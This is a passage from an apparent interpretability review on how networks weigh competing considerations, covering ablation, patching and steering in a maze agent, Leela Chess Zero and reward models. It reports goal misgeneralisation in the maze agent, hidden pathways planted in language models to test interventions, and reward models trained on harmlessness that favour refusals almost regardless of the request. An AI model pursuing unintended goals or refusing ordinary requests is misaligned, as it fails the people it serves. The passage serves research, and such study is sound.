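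The researcher also chooses the number of features, which affects what they find. A small autoencoder might have one feature for exposed kings where a larger one has three, for open files, open diagonals and missing pawns. Suppose the single feature adds 0.15 to v in 30% of positions, an average of 0.045 over all positions. If each of the three adds the same 0.15 in only 10% of positions, each averages 0.015, and a researcher who ranks features by average effect could overlook the consideration even though it is as important as before. A general feature can also stay inactive wherever a more specific one activates, a problem known as *absorption*.

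Features can also merge. One Maia-3 feature is active either for queenside castling or for tension between two particular pawns, so steering it would affect both. The same information can also recur across layers. In BT4, three features in layers 1, 7 and 8 represent a bishop's control of a square. Their directions are nearly parallel, and removing any one of them has little effect. Both transcoder studies report results for only one number of features, so it is unclear which features would still appear if that number changed.

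Completeness is harder still to establish. The modules of Lin and colleagues reproduce more than 60% of the variance in every component they replace, so up to 40% could be unaccounted for. Monroe and colleagues report a reconstruction error of 1.6%, but even an omission that small can decide a close choice. Earlier researchers could score autoencoders on how well their descriptive features recovered the locations of chess pieces, but there is no known list of considerations to score against. A partial substitute would be to run the network on the reconstructed activations and count how often its move changes. If the move changes more often in a conflict set than in equally unusual positions without a conflict, the features have probably missed something that the network uses to weigh one consideration against another.

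## Testing by intervention whether a representation affects the choice

Researchers test whether a representation affects the choice by changing activations while the network runs, mainly through ablation, activation patching and steering. Probes and regressions on concept scores cannot show whether a representation has this effect.

### Three ways to change activations

*Ablation* switches off part of a network by replacing that part's activations with zeros, their average over many inputs, or their values from another input (*resampling*). The researcher then measures how much the output changes. If a chess network starts choosing a reckless attack once a king-safety feature is off, the feature was counting against the attack. If nothing changes, the feature may still matter, because another part of the network may have supplied the same information.

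*Activation patching* copies activations between two chosen inputs. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs. The clean run processes a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores the activations. The corrupted run processes "The Colosseum is in". The patched run repeats the corrupted prompt, but with one component's activations copied from the clean run. If the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris, that component carries information that affects the answer. The usual measure is

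$$\text{effect}=\frac{D_{\text{patched}}-D_{\text{corrupted}}}{D_{\text{clean}}-D_{\text{corrupted}}},$$

where D is the model's raw score for "Paris" minus its raw score for "Rome". If D is 3 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and 1 in the patched run, the component restores half the difference. Zhang and Nanda prefer this to measuring the probability of "Paris", which can miss components that count *against* an answer. If the probability is already near zero in the corrupted run, such a component can't lower it much further. Anyone studying trade-offs needs to detect these components, since some considerations count against the chosen option.

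*Steering* adds a vector to the activations, **h**′ = **h** + α**v**. The vector **v** is often the difference between activations on inputs with and without some property, and α sets the strength and sign. The researcher measures how behaviour changes with α and ideally compares the effect with that of random vectors of the same length. If steering changes behaviour, later layers respond to this direction, but the network may not rely on it in normal operation. Researchers have steered chess networks towards attack or safety, and language models towards named values. How much such experiments can establish is easier to see in a simpler agent that moves a mouse through a maze.

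### A maze agent with two goals

Langosco and colleagues trained this agent for *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent remains competent in new situations but pursues a goal that its designers didn't intend. The agent sees a picture of the maze and gets a reward when the mouse reaches the cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the 5 × 5 area in the top-right corner, so going to the corner and going to the cheese were nearly the same thing. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes towards the corner.

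In one of the first attempts to find goals inside a trained agent, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, started with this behaviour. They collected about 5,000 mazes with a *decision square*, where the path to the cheese and the path to the corner separate. These mazes are in effect a conflict set. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always guessing "cheese" is right 71.4% of the time. A logistic regression on three distances predicted the outcome with 82.4% accuracy:

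| Distance | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|
| Straight line from the cheese to the top-right corner | 75.9% |
| Steps from the decision square to the cheese | 81.9% |
| Straight line from the decision square to the cheese | 81.7% |

All three have negative weights, so the mouse is less likely to go for the cheese as any of them grows. The last is surprising because the mouse can't walk through walls, so only the number of steps should matter. Mini and colleagues conclude that seeing cheese nearby helps trigger pursuit of it.

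The evidence that the straight-line distance to the cheese affects the network's choice is fairly thin. Leaving this distance out of the regression lowers its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points. The researchers also ran the regression on 13 networks, each trained with a different cheese area size. The weight on this distance was zero in three of them and positive in one, while the other two weights were negative in all 13. The distance probably affects the main network's choice, but this is not a general rule for agents trained this way.

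### Eleven channels that track the cheese

About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of numbers, for a total of 32,768 numbers. Mini and colleagues inspected plots and found 11 channels with high activations at the position of the cheese.

They tested these channels by resampling, replacing their activations with those from another maze. If the channels matter only because they record where the cheese is, the replacement should have no effect when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. Across 200 mazes, the replacement changed the preferred action at the decision square in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place, and in 40% when it was somewhere else. The channels therefore affect the choice, largely through the position of the cheese. The 11% means either that they also carry something else or that combining activations from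 two mazes disrupts the network.

A second test gave weaker results. It measured the average change in the action probabilities over every open square of 30 mazes:

| Resampled channels | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels, chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

As expected, only the cheese-tracking channels have a larger effect when the cheese moves. But 70% of their effect remains when the cheese stays in the same place. This may be partly because moving the cheese changes the best action on only some squares, so averaging over the whole maze dilutes the effect of the move.

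Mini and colleagues then edited the activations by hand. Setting a single number in channel 55 to +5.5 often sent the mouse to the matching part of the maze, even past the real cheese. To measure the effect, they removed the cheese and calculated the average probability per step (a geometric mean) that the mouse would walk directly to the target. In 13 × 13 mazes, the average was 0.647 with the edit to channel 55 and 0.695 with smaller edits to all 11 channels. Over a ten-step path, these averages give only a 1.3% and 2.6% chance, respectively, of reaching the target without a wasted move. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese.

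### Steering towards the cheese and the corner

The study also tested two steering vectors at the same layer. The *cheese vector* is the activations for a maze with cheese minus those for the same maze without it. Subtracting it made the mouse much less likely to go for the cheese in a test on 100 mazes, but adding it had no effect. The *top-right vector* is the difference in activations between a maze and a version of it with an open path to the extreme top-right square. Adding it made the mouse more likely to head for the corner, but subtracting it didn't make the mouse less likely to go there. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) mentions similar asymmetries in language models.

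The cheese vector seems to represent "there is cheese *here*". Subtracting it often had the same effect as hiding the cheese, and a vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. Adding the vector may therefore change nothing when the network already detects the cheese, which would explain the asymmetry.

Subtracting the cheese vector while adding the top-right vector produced both effects in the maze that the paper shows. We would expect this if the network represents the two attractions separately at this layer, but one example is weak evidence.

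### Where the corner comes in

Mini and colleagues found no set of channels for the corner comparable to the 11 for the cheese. A follow-up on the same network, *localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, examined the last convolutional layer, just before the layers that choose the action. Several channels there correspond to directions. For example, when the sum of the activations in channel 121 is high, the mouse almost always goes up. In mazes like those in training, up is then also the way to the cheese, but in other mazes it is more often the way to the corner.

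The follow-up set channel 121 to zero in 1,000 mazes with the cheese at the bottom right. The mouse found the cheese in 52% of them, up from 40%. This shows that the channel affects the choice, but not that it represents the corner as a goal. The mouse starts at the bottom left and rarely needs to go up to reach cheese at the bottom right, so weakening any tendency to go up should help. The same ablation might well hurt if the cheese were at the top left.

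Channel 121 can point towards either the cheese or the corner, so by this layer the network has at least partly turned the two goals into a single recommended direction. If the network weighs the goals against each other, much of the weighing probably happens between the middle layer and this one. But the network may not represent a corner at all, since a general tendency to move up and right would produce much of the same behaviour.

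### A place to go and the value of going there

The experiments support the claim that the agent pursues two goals depending on the context, and that it represents the position of the cheese redundantly. They provide much less evidence about how the network *values* the cheese. Editing channel 55 changes where the network locates the cheese, but an agent that avoided cheese would also need to represent its location.

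The edits apparently give the network a new target location but leave the trade-off between the target and the corner much as it was. The mouse was harder to redirect to squares far from its usual route to the corner, just as it often ignores real cheese that is far from the corner.

Increasing a representation of value, by contrast, should make the mouse go for cheese it would otherwise have ignored, wherever the cheese is, without changing the cheese's apparent location. In the regression, this would raise the predicted chance of choosing the cheese at every distance. The cheese vector fails this test because it depends on location and adding it does nothing. The top-right vector is a better candidate, and Mini and colleagues suggest that it raises the priority of the corner. But the two mazes used to build it differ in whether the mouse can reach the extreme top-right square, so the vector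 may only represent that an open path exists.

### Activations that the network never produces

An intervention can put a network into a state that no real input would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius r around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from the point (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is 1.41r from the centre and so outside the disc, although both coordinates came from real activations. Grant and colleagues call such a divergence harmless if later layers ignore it, and pernicious if it activates pathways the network doesn't normally use.

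The maze experiments carry this risk to different degrees. Real cheese changes at least 11 channels together, so adding 5.5 to channel 55 alone may not resemble any natural state. Resampling uses real values but can combine one maze's walls with information from another. Zeroing is reasonable for channel 121, which is often near zero, but makes little sense for channel 7 in the same layer, whose values range from about 20 to 55. In language models, Zhang and Nanda found that some layers could look two to five times as important when they corrupted the prompt with random noise as when they swapped in another real name.

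A simple safeguard is to measure how far the changed activations are from normal ones. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) flags patched activations that are unusually far from a component's normal distribution. But Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, found that distance is a poor guide. In four language models, they planted hidden pathways that were inactive on every test prompt but that an intervention could activate. By switching the pathways off, they could tell which successful interventions had depended on them. In a task about choosing "he" or "she", distance to the nearest natural activation identified those interventions with an AUROC of only 0.21 to 0.46, where 0.5 is chance.

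Their own method holds neurons in later layers within their normal ranges and measures how much of the effect remains. It reached 0.82 or more when the pathway pushed individual neurons outside those ranges, but was much less reliable when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination of values was unusual.

The problem may be rare in practice. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal ranges. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one kind of intervention, which the researchers had optimised to produce the desired answer without using the genuine signal. Interventions tuned for success therefore need the most checking. The +5.5 in the maze network is a mild case of such tuning, since Mini and colleagues tuned only that number, on a single maze.

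### Backup circuits and counterweights

Ablation can also make a component look less important than it is. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that ablating one attention layer of a language model increased another layer's effect, which partly made up for the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures this compensation by subtraction. If a component directly adds 0.5 to the score of the correct answer, but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up for 0.3. The maze network tracks the cheese with 11 channels and in other ways, so ablating any one channel could easily have a misleadingly small effect.

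Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that what looks like a backup switching on is often a component that was working against the ablated one all along. They varied the strength λ of a signal in models that judge statements true or false. At λ = 1 the signal is normal, at 0 it is absent, and at −1 it has the value for the opposite answer. Within this range, the contribution of most later components followed a straight line,

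$$E(\lambda)=\text{own}+\gamma\lambda.$$

Suppose a component has an own contribution of 0.5 and a γ of −1.5. It normally contributes 0.5 − 1.5 = −1, so it opposes the correct answer. When the signal is removed, it contributes +0.5. An ablation measures only these two points, so the component looks like a backup that has switched on. A true backup's contribution would stay flat until the signal had fallen far enough, and then rise. Of the 81 components tested, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Ahmad and colleagues selected components that promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the proportions may differ for other components.

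The same scale shows why the type of ablation matters. Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 for true statements and 2 for false ones, so 4 is neutral. Setting the activation to zero on a true statement gives λ = −2, which reverses the signal and doubles its strength. On a false statement, setting it to zero gives λ = +2, which doubles the correct signal. Setting it to 4 removes the signal in both cases.

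In a trade-off, a component whose contribution rises after an ablation could be a backup for the missing consideration or could represent an opposing one. Trying several intervention strengths helps to distinguish the two.

### Side effects on other considerations

Steering towards one consideration can shift others. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured how steering each of about 50 behaviours changed 67 behaviours in three language models. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs they tested were linked. The typical significant side effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, compared with about 0.007 for random vectors. For some pairs, the sign of the effect depended on which behaviour was steered. In one model, steering towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it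 less thorough. The similarity between two steering vectors explained at most 23% of the variation in these effects, so checking that the vectors point in different directions does not rule out side effects.

Suppose that steering a chess network with a "king safety" vector makes it decline a sacrifice. The vector may have increased the weight on king safety, but it may also have increased the weight on material or made every attacking move look worse. To help distinguish these explanations, researchers can probe later layers for the other considerations during steering, and test positions in which king safety and material favour the same move. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) reports that stronger steering generally increases side effects along with the intended effect, which is a reason to use the weakest intervention that works.

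### Other agents with competing options

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) steered an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. They built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent, and another 200 with a short and a long route for a box. They then added vectors from probes that predict the agent's future moves, marking the short route as unused and the long one as the one to take. In the last layer, this made the agent take the long route in 98.8% of levels, compared with 27.8% for random vectors of similar size, which served as a control. For boxes, the figures were 80.6% and 4.1%. The agent's internal plan therefore affects what it does. But because the intervention replaces one plan with another, it doesn't show how the agent came to prefer the short route.

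The findings about the maze network's internal channels come from one trained network, and retraining can change an agent's preferences. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that the random seed used in training can affect whether a maze agent follows the colour or the shape of its goal.

With many agents, more regular patterns appear. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 maze agents to reach one coloured shape, or first one and then another. They then let each agent choose between pairs of objects, and gave each object a score s such that

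$$P(A\text{ over }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}.$$

If a red cross scores 2 and a blue ring 1, the agent picks the cross 73% of the time. Scores fitted to some of the pairs correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.7% of the others. Preferences from the first stage of training persisted after the second. Brown and Young studied only behaviour, but their scores measure how much the agent favours an object regardless of where it is, which is the kind of quantity missing from the maze network. Researchers could train probes to predict these scores from the agents' activations, then change the activations to see whether the choices change accordingly.

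## Attack against safety in Leela Chess Zero, layer by layer

In many chess puzzles, attack conflicts with safety because the winning move gives up a piece. Sandmann and colleagues traced this conflict through the layers of a Leela Chess Zero network. In thousands of puzzles, an intermediate layer picks the winning move but the final output is a different move, usually a quiet one. The researchers argue that the late layers have learned a preference for safety that overrides a correct calculation. The first version of the study, posted in August 2025 as *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, described only how the preferred moves change from layer to layer. Later revisions added the experiments on safety.

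### Reading a move from an intermediate layer

The network is a transformer with 15 layers, numbered 0 to 14, and it keeps 768 numbers for each square of the board. Its policy head scores a move using the final numbers for the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on. Leela normally combines this network with a tree search, but most of the study uses the policy head alone and takes its most probable move.

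The *logit lens* applies a model's output head to an earlier layer. This shows roughly what the model would output if the remaining layers added nothing to the residual stream. In most language models it is easy to do, because nothing rescales the residual stream until just before the output. Leela's network rescales it twice in every layer:

$$\mathbf{h}'=\mathrm{LN}\big(\alpha\mathbf{h}+\mathrm{Attention}(\mathbf{h})\big),\qquad \mathbf{h}_{\text{next}}=\mathrm{LN}\big(\alpha\mathbf{h}'+\mathrm{MLP}(\mathbf{h}')\big).$$

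LN brings each square's numbers to a standard mean and spread, then applies learned scaling factors and adds learned constants. The fixed number α is about 2.34. The numbers after layer 6 are therefore not yet in the form the policy head was trained on. To read layer 6, Sandmann and colleagues run the whole network but zero the attention and MLP outputs of layers 7 to 14. They keep LN's scaling factors but drop its constants. Keeping the constants too changes the share of puzzles solved by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer.

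*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found the logit lens unreliable for some language models, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and noted that different layers may represent the same feature differently. The paper's alternative, the tuned lens, learns a translation from each layer to the final one. Sandmann and colleagues decided against the tuned lens because its training penalises any disagreement with the final output, and they wanted to study those disagreements.

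A tournament between the layers suggests that their readouts are meaningful. Playing each layer's top move gave an Elo rating of 609 after layer 0, 1,030 after layer 8 and 1,117 after layer 11. The rating then rose to 1,356 after layer 12, 1,670 after layer 13 and 2,268 for the full network. Garbled readouts would be unlikely to improve so steadily. But the middle layers still play weakly, so a correct move from one of them may be chosen for a bad reason.

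### Look-ahead inside the network

The claim that the network calculates a solution before discarding it builds on *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). In that paper, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker one does not. They count each player's turn as a separate move, so the third move is the player's next move after the opponent's reply.

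They made a small change to each position that spoiled the solution, then patched activations from the changed position into the original, one square at a time. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move would land lowered the log odds of the correct first move, ln(p/(1 − p)), by 1.88 on average, enough to cut a probability of 50% to 13%. The most important other square in each puzzle, excluding the changed square and the one where the first move lands, had an average effect of only 0.55.

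An attention head in layer 12 often carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's landing square, where the policy head can use it. Setting this one connection to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A probe identified the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on a network with random parameters.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended this work and found that the same network can process information up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play, though this varies greatly with the position. A LessWrong critique, *evidence against learned search in a chess playing neural*, argues that the results of Jenner and colleagues are just as consistent with a network that has learned to recognise patterns spanning several moves. That dispute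 matters less here because, on either view, the network represents a winning continuation and uses it to choose a move.

### Puzzles that the network solves and then gets wrong

Sandmann and colleagues searched about 900,000 puzzles for cases where the correct first move is the top choice at some intermediate layer but not in the output. They call these *forgotten puzzles*, though "overridden" fits their explanation better. They kept only difficult puzzles with a nearly forced reply, in which the network gave each of the player's later moves more than 50% probability after the earlier moves had been played. This left 8,648 overridden puzzles. For comparison, they collected 23,601 similarly difficult puzzles that the network solves.

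Of the overridden puzzles, 87.3% involve a sacrifice, meaning the player's material balance falls below its starting level at some point in the solution. In 68.3%, the network plays a quiet move instead of the correct one. The table follows one example, in which Black can force checkmate by giving up the queen.

| Black's move | Layer 0 | Layer 11 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
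| Queen captures on f1, forcing mate | 45.7% | 60.3% | 88.3% | 30.6% | 5.8% |
| Queen captures on h2, which loses | 23.8% | 23.3% | 3.3% | 3.1% | 0.2% |
| Queen retreats to c8 | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 2.4% | 37.0% |
| Queen retreats to d7 | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 7.4% | 24.7% |

The retreats are not actually safe. After either one, Stockfish rates Black nearly five pawns behind.

Layer 0 gives 98% of its probability to four captures by the queen, one of them the correct move and the other three blunders, so it seems to favour captures by the queen in general rather than recognise the correct one. The network clearly separates the right capture from the wrong ones only at layer 12, which contains the attention head that Jenner and colleagues identified. Early successes like this one may inflate the number of overridden puzzles, because a layer that favours captures and checks will sometimes find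 a sacrifice by luck.

The override also doesn't always happen at the very end. The correct move still ranks first after layer 13 in 43.7% of the overridden puzzles, but in the rest it has already lost first place.

### Evidence that look-ahead still works

If the intermediate layers found these moves only by luck, the look-ahead mechanism should have little to do with them. Sandmann and colleagues tested this by repeating the earlier experiments on the overridden puzzles. They counted look-ahead as present if patching the third move's landing square had a larger effect than 95% of patches to random squares. By this measure, it was present in 85.9% of the 5,597 puzzles suitable for the test. Probes recovered the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles.

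Look-ahead could be present without causing a layer to pick the correct move. To test this, the researchers took 2,068 puzzles where look-ahead was present and the correct move ranked first after layer 13, and cut the connection in the layer 12 head. The correct move then lost first place in 29.9% of cases, compared with 9.8% when they cut the head's other 4,095 connections. A head in layer 13 partly backs up the layer 12 head, and cutting the corresponding connections in both raised the figure to 44.4%.

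So look-ahead clearly contributes to some of the intermediate solutions. These percentages are minimums, since the information may also travel by other routes. But the experiment doesn't show that look-ahead produced the correct move in most overridden puzzles, and it provides little evidence about puzzles where that move ranked first only in early layers.

### Ruling out the training target

The network might also play safe because its training targets favoured safe moves. Leela's policy head, like AlphaZero's, learns to match the results of a search, and that search could have missed the sacrifices. Sandmann and colleagues ran the search on every overridden puzzle with the settings used to generate the training data. On average, it gave 93.1% of its visits to the correct move, which was also the most visited move in 99.4% of puzzles. If these positions had come up in training, the target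 would have favoured the correct move. Most of them probably never did, so the network had to generalise from other positions, where caution may usually have been correct.

The value head also seems to favour the correct move. When the researchers played each possible move and evaluated the resulting positions, the value head preferred the position after the correct move in 97.0% of overridden puzzles. But it seems to miss the win until that move is played. Its average estimate of the winning chance is only 21.6% in the puzzle position and 75.6% after the correct move. In solved puzzles, the average before the move is 63.0%. In the queen sacrifice above, the estimate rises from 1.4% to 99.8%.

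Both heads therefore underestimate the position before the sacrifice. This weakens the case that the network fully solves the position and a final preference then overrides the solution. The network may instead have found the right line without establishing that it wins, in which case a safer move is a reasonable choice.

With search limited to 32 positions, Leela solves 78.3% of these puzzles, and with 2,048 positions it solves 99.1%. Taking the policy from layer 13 instead of the final layer raises the 32-position figure to 86.4%. But without search, layer 13 gets only 76.7% of the solved puzzles right, so the final layer is not simply a source of mistakes.

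### Measuring what each layer prefers

To find out what the late layers favour, Sandmann and colleagues measured how each layer's preferred moves would change Stockfish 8's sub-scores. If Δcₘ is the change in concept c after move m, and π_ℓ(m) is the probability that layer ℓ gives the move, the layer's *concept preference* is

$$\Delta c_\ell=\sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\Delta c_m.$$

This is the average change in the concept across the legal moves, weighted by the layer's probability for each move. In an invented example, a position has three legal moves. A sacrifice lowers the player's own king safety by 40 centipawns, a retreat raises it by 20, and a pawn move leaves it unchanged.

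| | Sacrifice | Retreat | Pawn move | Preference for own king safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on king safety | −40 | +20 | 0 | |
| Probability in a middle layer | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −28 + 4 + 0 = −24 |
| Probability in the output | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | −4 + 16 + 0 = +12 |

The researchers averaged this measure over 10,000 positions from games between chess engines, not from puzzles. They focused on four sub-scores: the safety of the player's king, the vulnerability of the opponent's king, the player's threats and the opponent's threats. Early and middle layers favour moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. From about layer 11, the preference shifts towards protecting the player's king and reducing the opponent's threats. The four preferences have similar values by the output, so attacking moves are still favoured after the shift towards safety.

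Unlike the weights in the AlphaZero regressions, concept preference does not hold the other concepts fixed. If the retreat in the example also saved a rook, it might be the output's top move only because of the rook, and the concept preference for king safety would still be +12.

The late shift may also reflect better chess. The readouts gain more than 1,100 Elo points between layer 11 and the output, and stronger players are better at noticing when they need to answer a threat. We would expect this improvement to increase the preference for reducing the opponent's threats, even if the network had no general bias towards safety. The averages don't separate the two explanations, because they come from ordinary positions where answering a threat is often the best move. The measure also covers only one move ahead, so it includes the immediate loss from a sacrifice but not the checkmate that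 follows.

### Steering against safety

To test whether the preference for safety causes the errors, Sandmann and colleagues steered the network against it. For each concept and layer, they calculated the gradient of the output's concept preference with respect to that layer's activations. The gradient is the direction in which a small change to the activations raises the preference fastest. They averaged it over all 64 squares in 10,000 positions and used the result as a steering vector on every square. The positions came from ordinary games, so the puzzles did not influence the vector's direction. The steering strength ranged from −1.5 to +1.5 times the average length of the layer's activations.

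The researchers tested the steering on a general set of 10,000 puzzles, of which the unsteered network solves 88.6%. They chose the best strength on a random half of the puzzles, measured the solve rate on the other half, and repeated this for 200 random splits. Reducing the emphasis on the opponent's threats at layer 13 helped most, raising the solve rate to 92.4%. For all four concepts, the network solved more puzzles when steered away from safety or towards attack. Fifty random directions, tested in the same way, had a much smaller effect.

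At a fixed strength of −0.5, the best setting solved 519 additional puzzles in the general set and lost 129, about 1.5% of those the network had previously solved. The researchers also applied this setting to the collection of overridden puzzles, excluding the 53 that appear in the general set. It recovered 71.7% of the remaining 8,595. This is good evidence that the effect carries over to new puzzles, but it can't show how often steering makes the network fail puzzles it had solved, because the network had failed every puzzle in this collection.

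The setting solved 62.4% of the overridden puzzles in the general set and 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved. These percentages and the total of 519 newly solved puzzles imply that about 280 had been overridden and about 240 had no earlier solution to restore. Almost half of the improvement must therefore come from something other than undoing an override, such as a general shift toward attacking moves.

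Steering in early layers gives better evidence of an override. Increasing the emphasis on the opponent's king vulnerability at layer 2 raised the solve rate to 92.1%. In the 240 overridden puzzles that the model solved with this steering, the correct move's probability stayed close to its usual values in the intermediate layers. About three quarters of the gain in its log odds came in the final layer. The early steering therefore worked mainly by changing what the final layer did, rather than by helping earlier layers find a stronger solution.

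### Whether "safety" is the right explanation

The four concepts are stand-ins for safety, since nobody knows how the network represents it, or whether it does. Sandmann and colleagues acknowledge that they chose to group the concepts under "safety", but argue that four independently defined concepts all gave the same result. The concepts are less independent than this suggests, because Stockfish uses one function for king safety and another for threats, and applies both to each player. The results also differed. The player's own king safety, the most literal measure of safety, helped only in the last layers and reached at most 90.9%, while the other three reached between 91.8% and 92.4%.

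Many of the other Stockfish concepts also improved the solve rate more than random directions did. The researchers attribute this to correlations between these concepts and the kinds of moves that solve puzzles. Such correlations could also explain the safety results. In 98.3% of the overridden puzzles, the solution starts with a capture, a check or a sacrifice, so steering could work by making such moves more likely, regardless of their risk.

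To test this, the researchers measured how closely each of 31 concepts tracks captures, checks, sacrifices and quiet moves. Concepts that tracked these move types more closely tended to recover more of the overridden puzzles when used for steering at layer 13 (correlation 0.45). The researchers then fitted this relationship on the 27 concepts other than the four safety concepts and used it to predict how well those four would do. Three of them did better than predicted, by 1.7 to 3.2 times the typical deviation, while the player's own king safety was only slightly above the prediction.

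Move types therefore explain part of the effect but probably not all of it. Safety is still hard to separate from avoiding sacrifices, because a sacrifice usually leaves a piece for the opponent to capture, which can raise Stockfish's score for the opponent's threats. Sandmann and colleagues accept this overlap and count avoiding sacrifices as part of safe play.

A larger problem, which the researchers acknowledge, is that cautious play does badly in puzzles, so a bolder network looks better on them than it would in ordinary games. Even so, the 129 lost puzzles show that boldness can hurt here too. A fairer test would add positions where a sacrifice looks promising but fails. The network should still reject most of these sacrifices if steering only stopped a bias from overruling correct calculations, but it would make many more errors if steering made it reckless. Full games between the steered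 and unsteered networks would show whether the change helps overall.

Even a successful test would not locate a variable for safety inside the network. The steering vector is constructed to change which moves the network outputs, and a direction that does this can exist for almost any property that differs between moves, even an irrelevant one such as the number of pawns on dark squares. At layer 13, only one layer remains before the policy head, so the intervention comes close to adjusting the move probabilities directly. Random directions control for general disruption of the network, but not for this targeted effect, because they don't target any property of the moves. Other Stockfish concepts are a better control because they are given the same kind of gradient.

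Sandmann and colleagues acknowledge that they have not explained how the network implements the preference. Their measurements suggest that the final layer's MLP plays a large part in reshaping the move probabilities, so researchers could train a probe for the opponent's threats on the layer before it, then change only the direction that the probe finds. If the network then chose the sacrifice in overridden puzzles, while its material estimate and look-ahead stayed the same, there would be much better evidence that a representation of threats had been counting against the sacrifice.

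The causal experiments cover only this network. Four other Leela networks, with different widths, depths and training runs, also find correct solutions in earlier layers and drop them before the output, so the pattern is not unique to this network. Whether a preference for safety causes it in those networks is untested.

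## Helpfulness against harmlessness inside reward models

A conversation has no final result for a network to predict, so developers of chat models often train a separate network, the *reward model*, to imitate human judgement. It takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number, so it is the closest counterpart to a chess network's value head. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the chat model learns to write responses that score highly. When helpfulness and harmlessness favour different responses, the reward model has to trade one off against the other in that single number.

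### Learning a score from comparisons

Developers usually start with a pretrained language model and replace its output head with one that returns a single score, r. Each training example has a prompt p, a response y⁺ that a person preferred and a response y⁻ that the person rejected. Training adjusts the parameters θ to minimise the *Bradley–Terry loss*,

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(p,y^+)-r_\theta(p,y^-)\big)\big],$$

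where σ turns the difference between the scores into a probability, as in Brown and Young's scores for maze agents. The loss is 0.31 if the preferred response scores 1 point higher and 1.31 if it scores 1 point lower. Adding 5 to every score changes nothing, so a reward of 0 has no fixed meaning, whereas AlphaZero's v is 0 in an even game.

Many reward models learn from HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset with one part for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. In the helpfulness part, crowdworkers picked the more helpful and honest of two responses. In the harmlessness part, they tried to provoke the model and picked the *more harmful* response, which was then labeled as the rejected one. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) acknowledges that the harmlessness data taught models what to avoid but not how to answer a harmful request well,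 and that a flat refusal was probably enough for a very good score. Models trained on only one part did much worse than chance on the other.

### Specialists and mixed models

Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, looked for this conflict inside the network. They trained reward models on the helpful part, the harmless part or both, starting from three sizes of SmolLM2 (135 million to 1.7 billion parameters) and three of GPT-2. With three random seeds each, this gave 54 models. The tests were 17 helpfulness tasks and 8 harmlessness tasks, in which the model has to score the best response above one or more worse ones. Four of the tasks show how the models differ:

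| Training data | Harmful requests (should refuse) | Alarming but harmless requests (should answer) | Ordinary instructions | Instructions with a tempting wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 98.7% | 5.8% | 17.8% | 74.3% |
| Helpful | 11.5% | 91.4% | 87.4% | 23.5% |
| Both | 86.1% | 63.9% | 88.4% | 21.4% |

One kind of specialist scores refusals higher almost regardless of the request, and the other scores answers higher. Over the first two columns, the mixed models average 75%, while both kinds of specialist are close to 50%.

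The harmless models do best in the last column. Tanwar and Atanasova suggest that harmlessness training makes a model more robust to deceptive responses. But the harmless models also score the *worse* response to ordinary instructions higher 82% of the time. A model that simply gives lower scores to responses that look helpful would produce both results, because the wrong answers in the last column look helpful.

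To measure how much the mixed models keep of what the specialists can do, the study defines *retention*,

$$\text{Retention}=\frac{|C_{HS}\cap(C_H\cup C_S)|}{|C_H\cup C_S|},$$

where C_H, C_S and C_HS are the sets of test cases that the helpful, harmless and mixed models get right. Retention averages 0.57 on helpfulness tasks and 0.62 on harmlessness tasks. It reaches 0.96 on one set of ordinary instructions and falls to 0.24 on the instructions with a tempting wrong answer.

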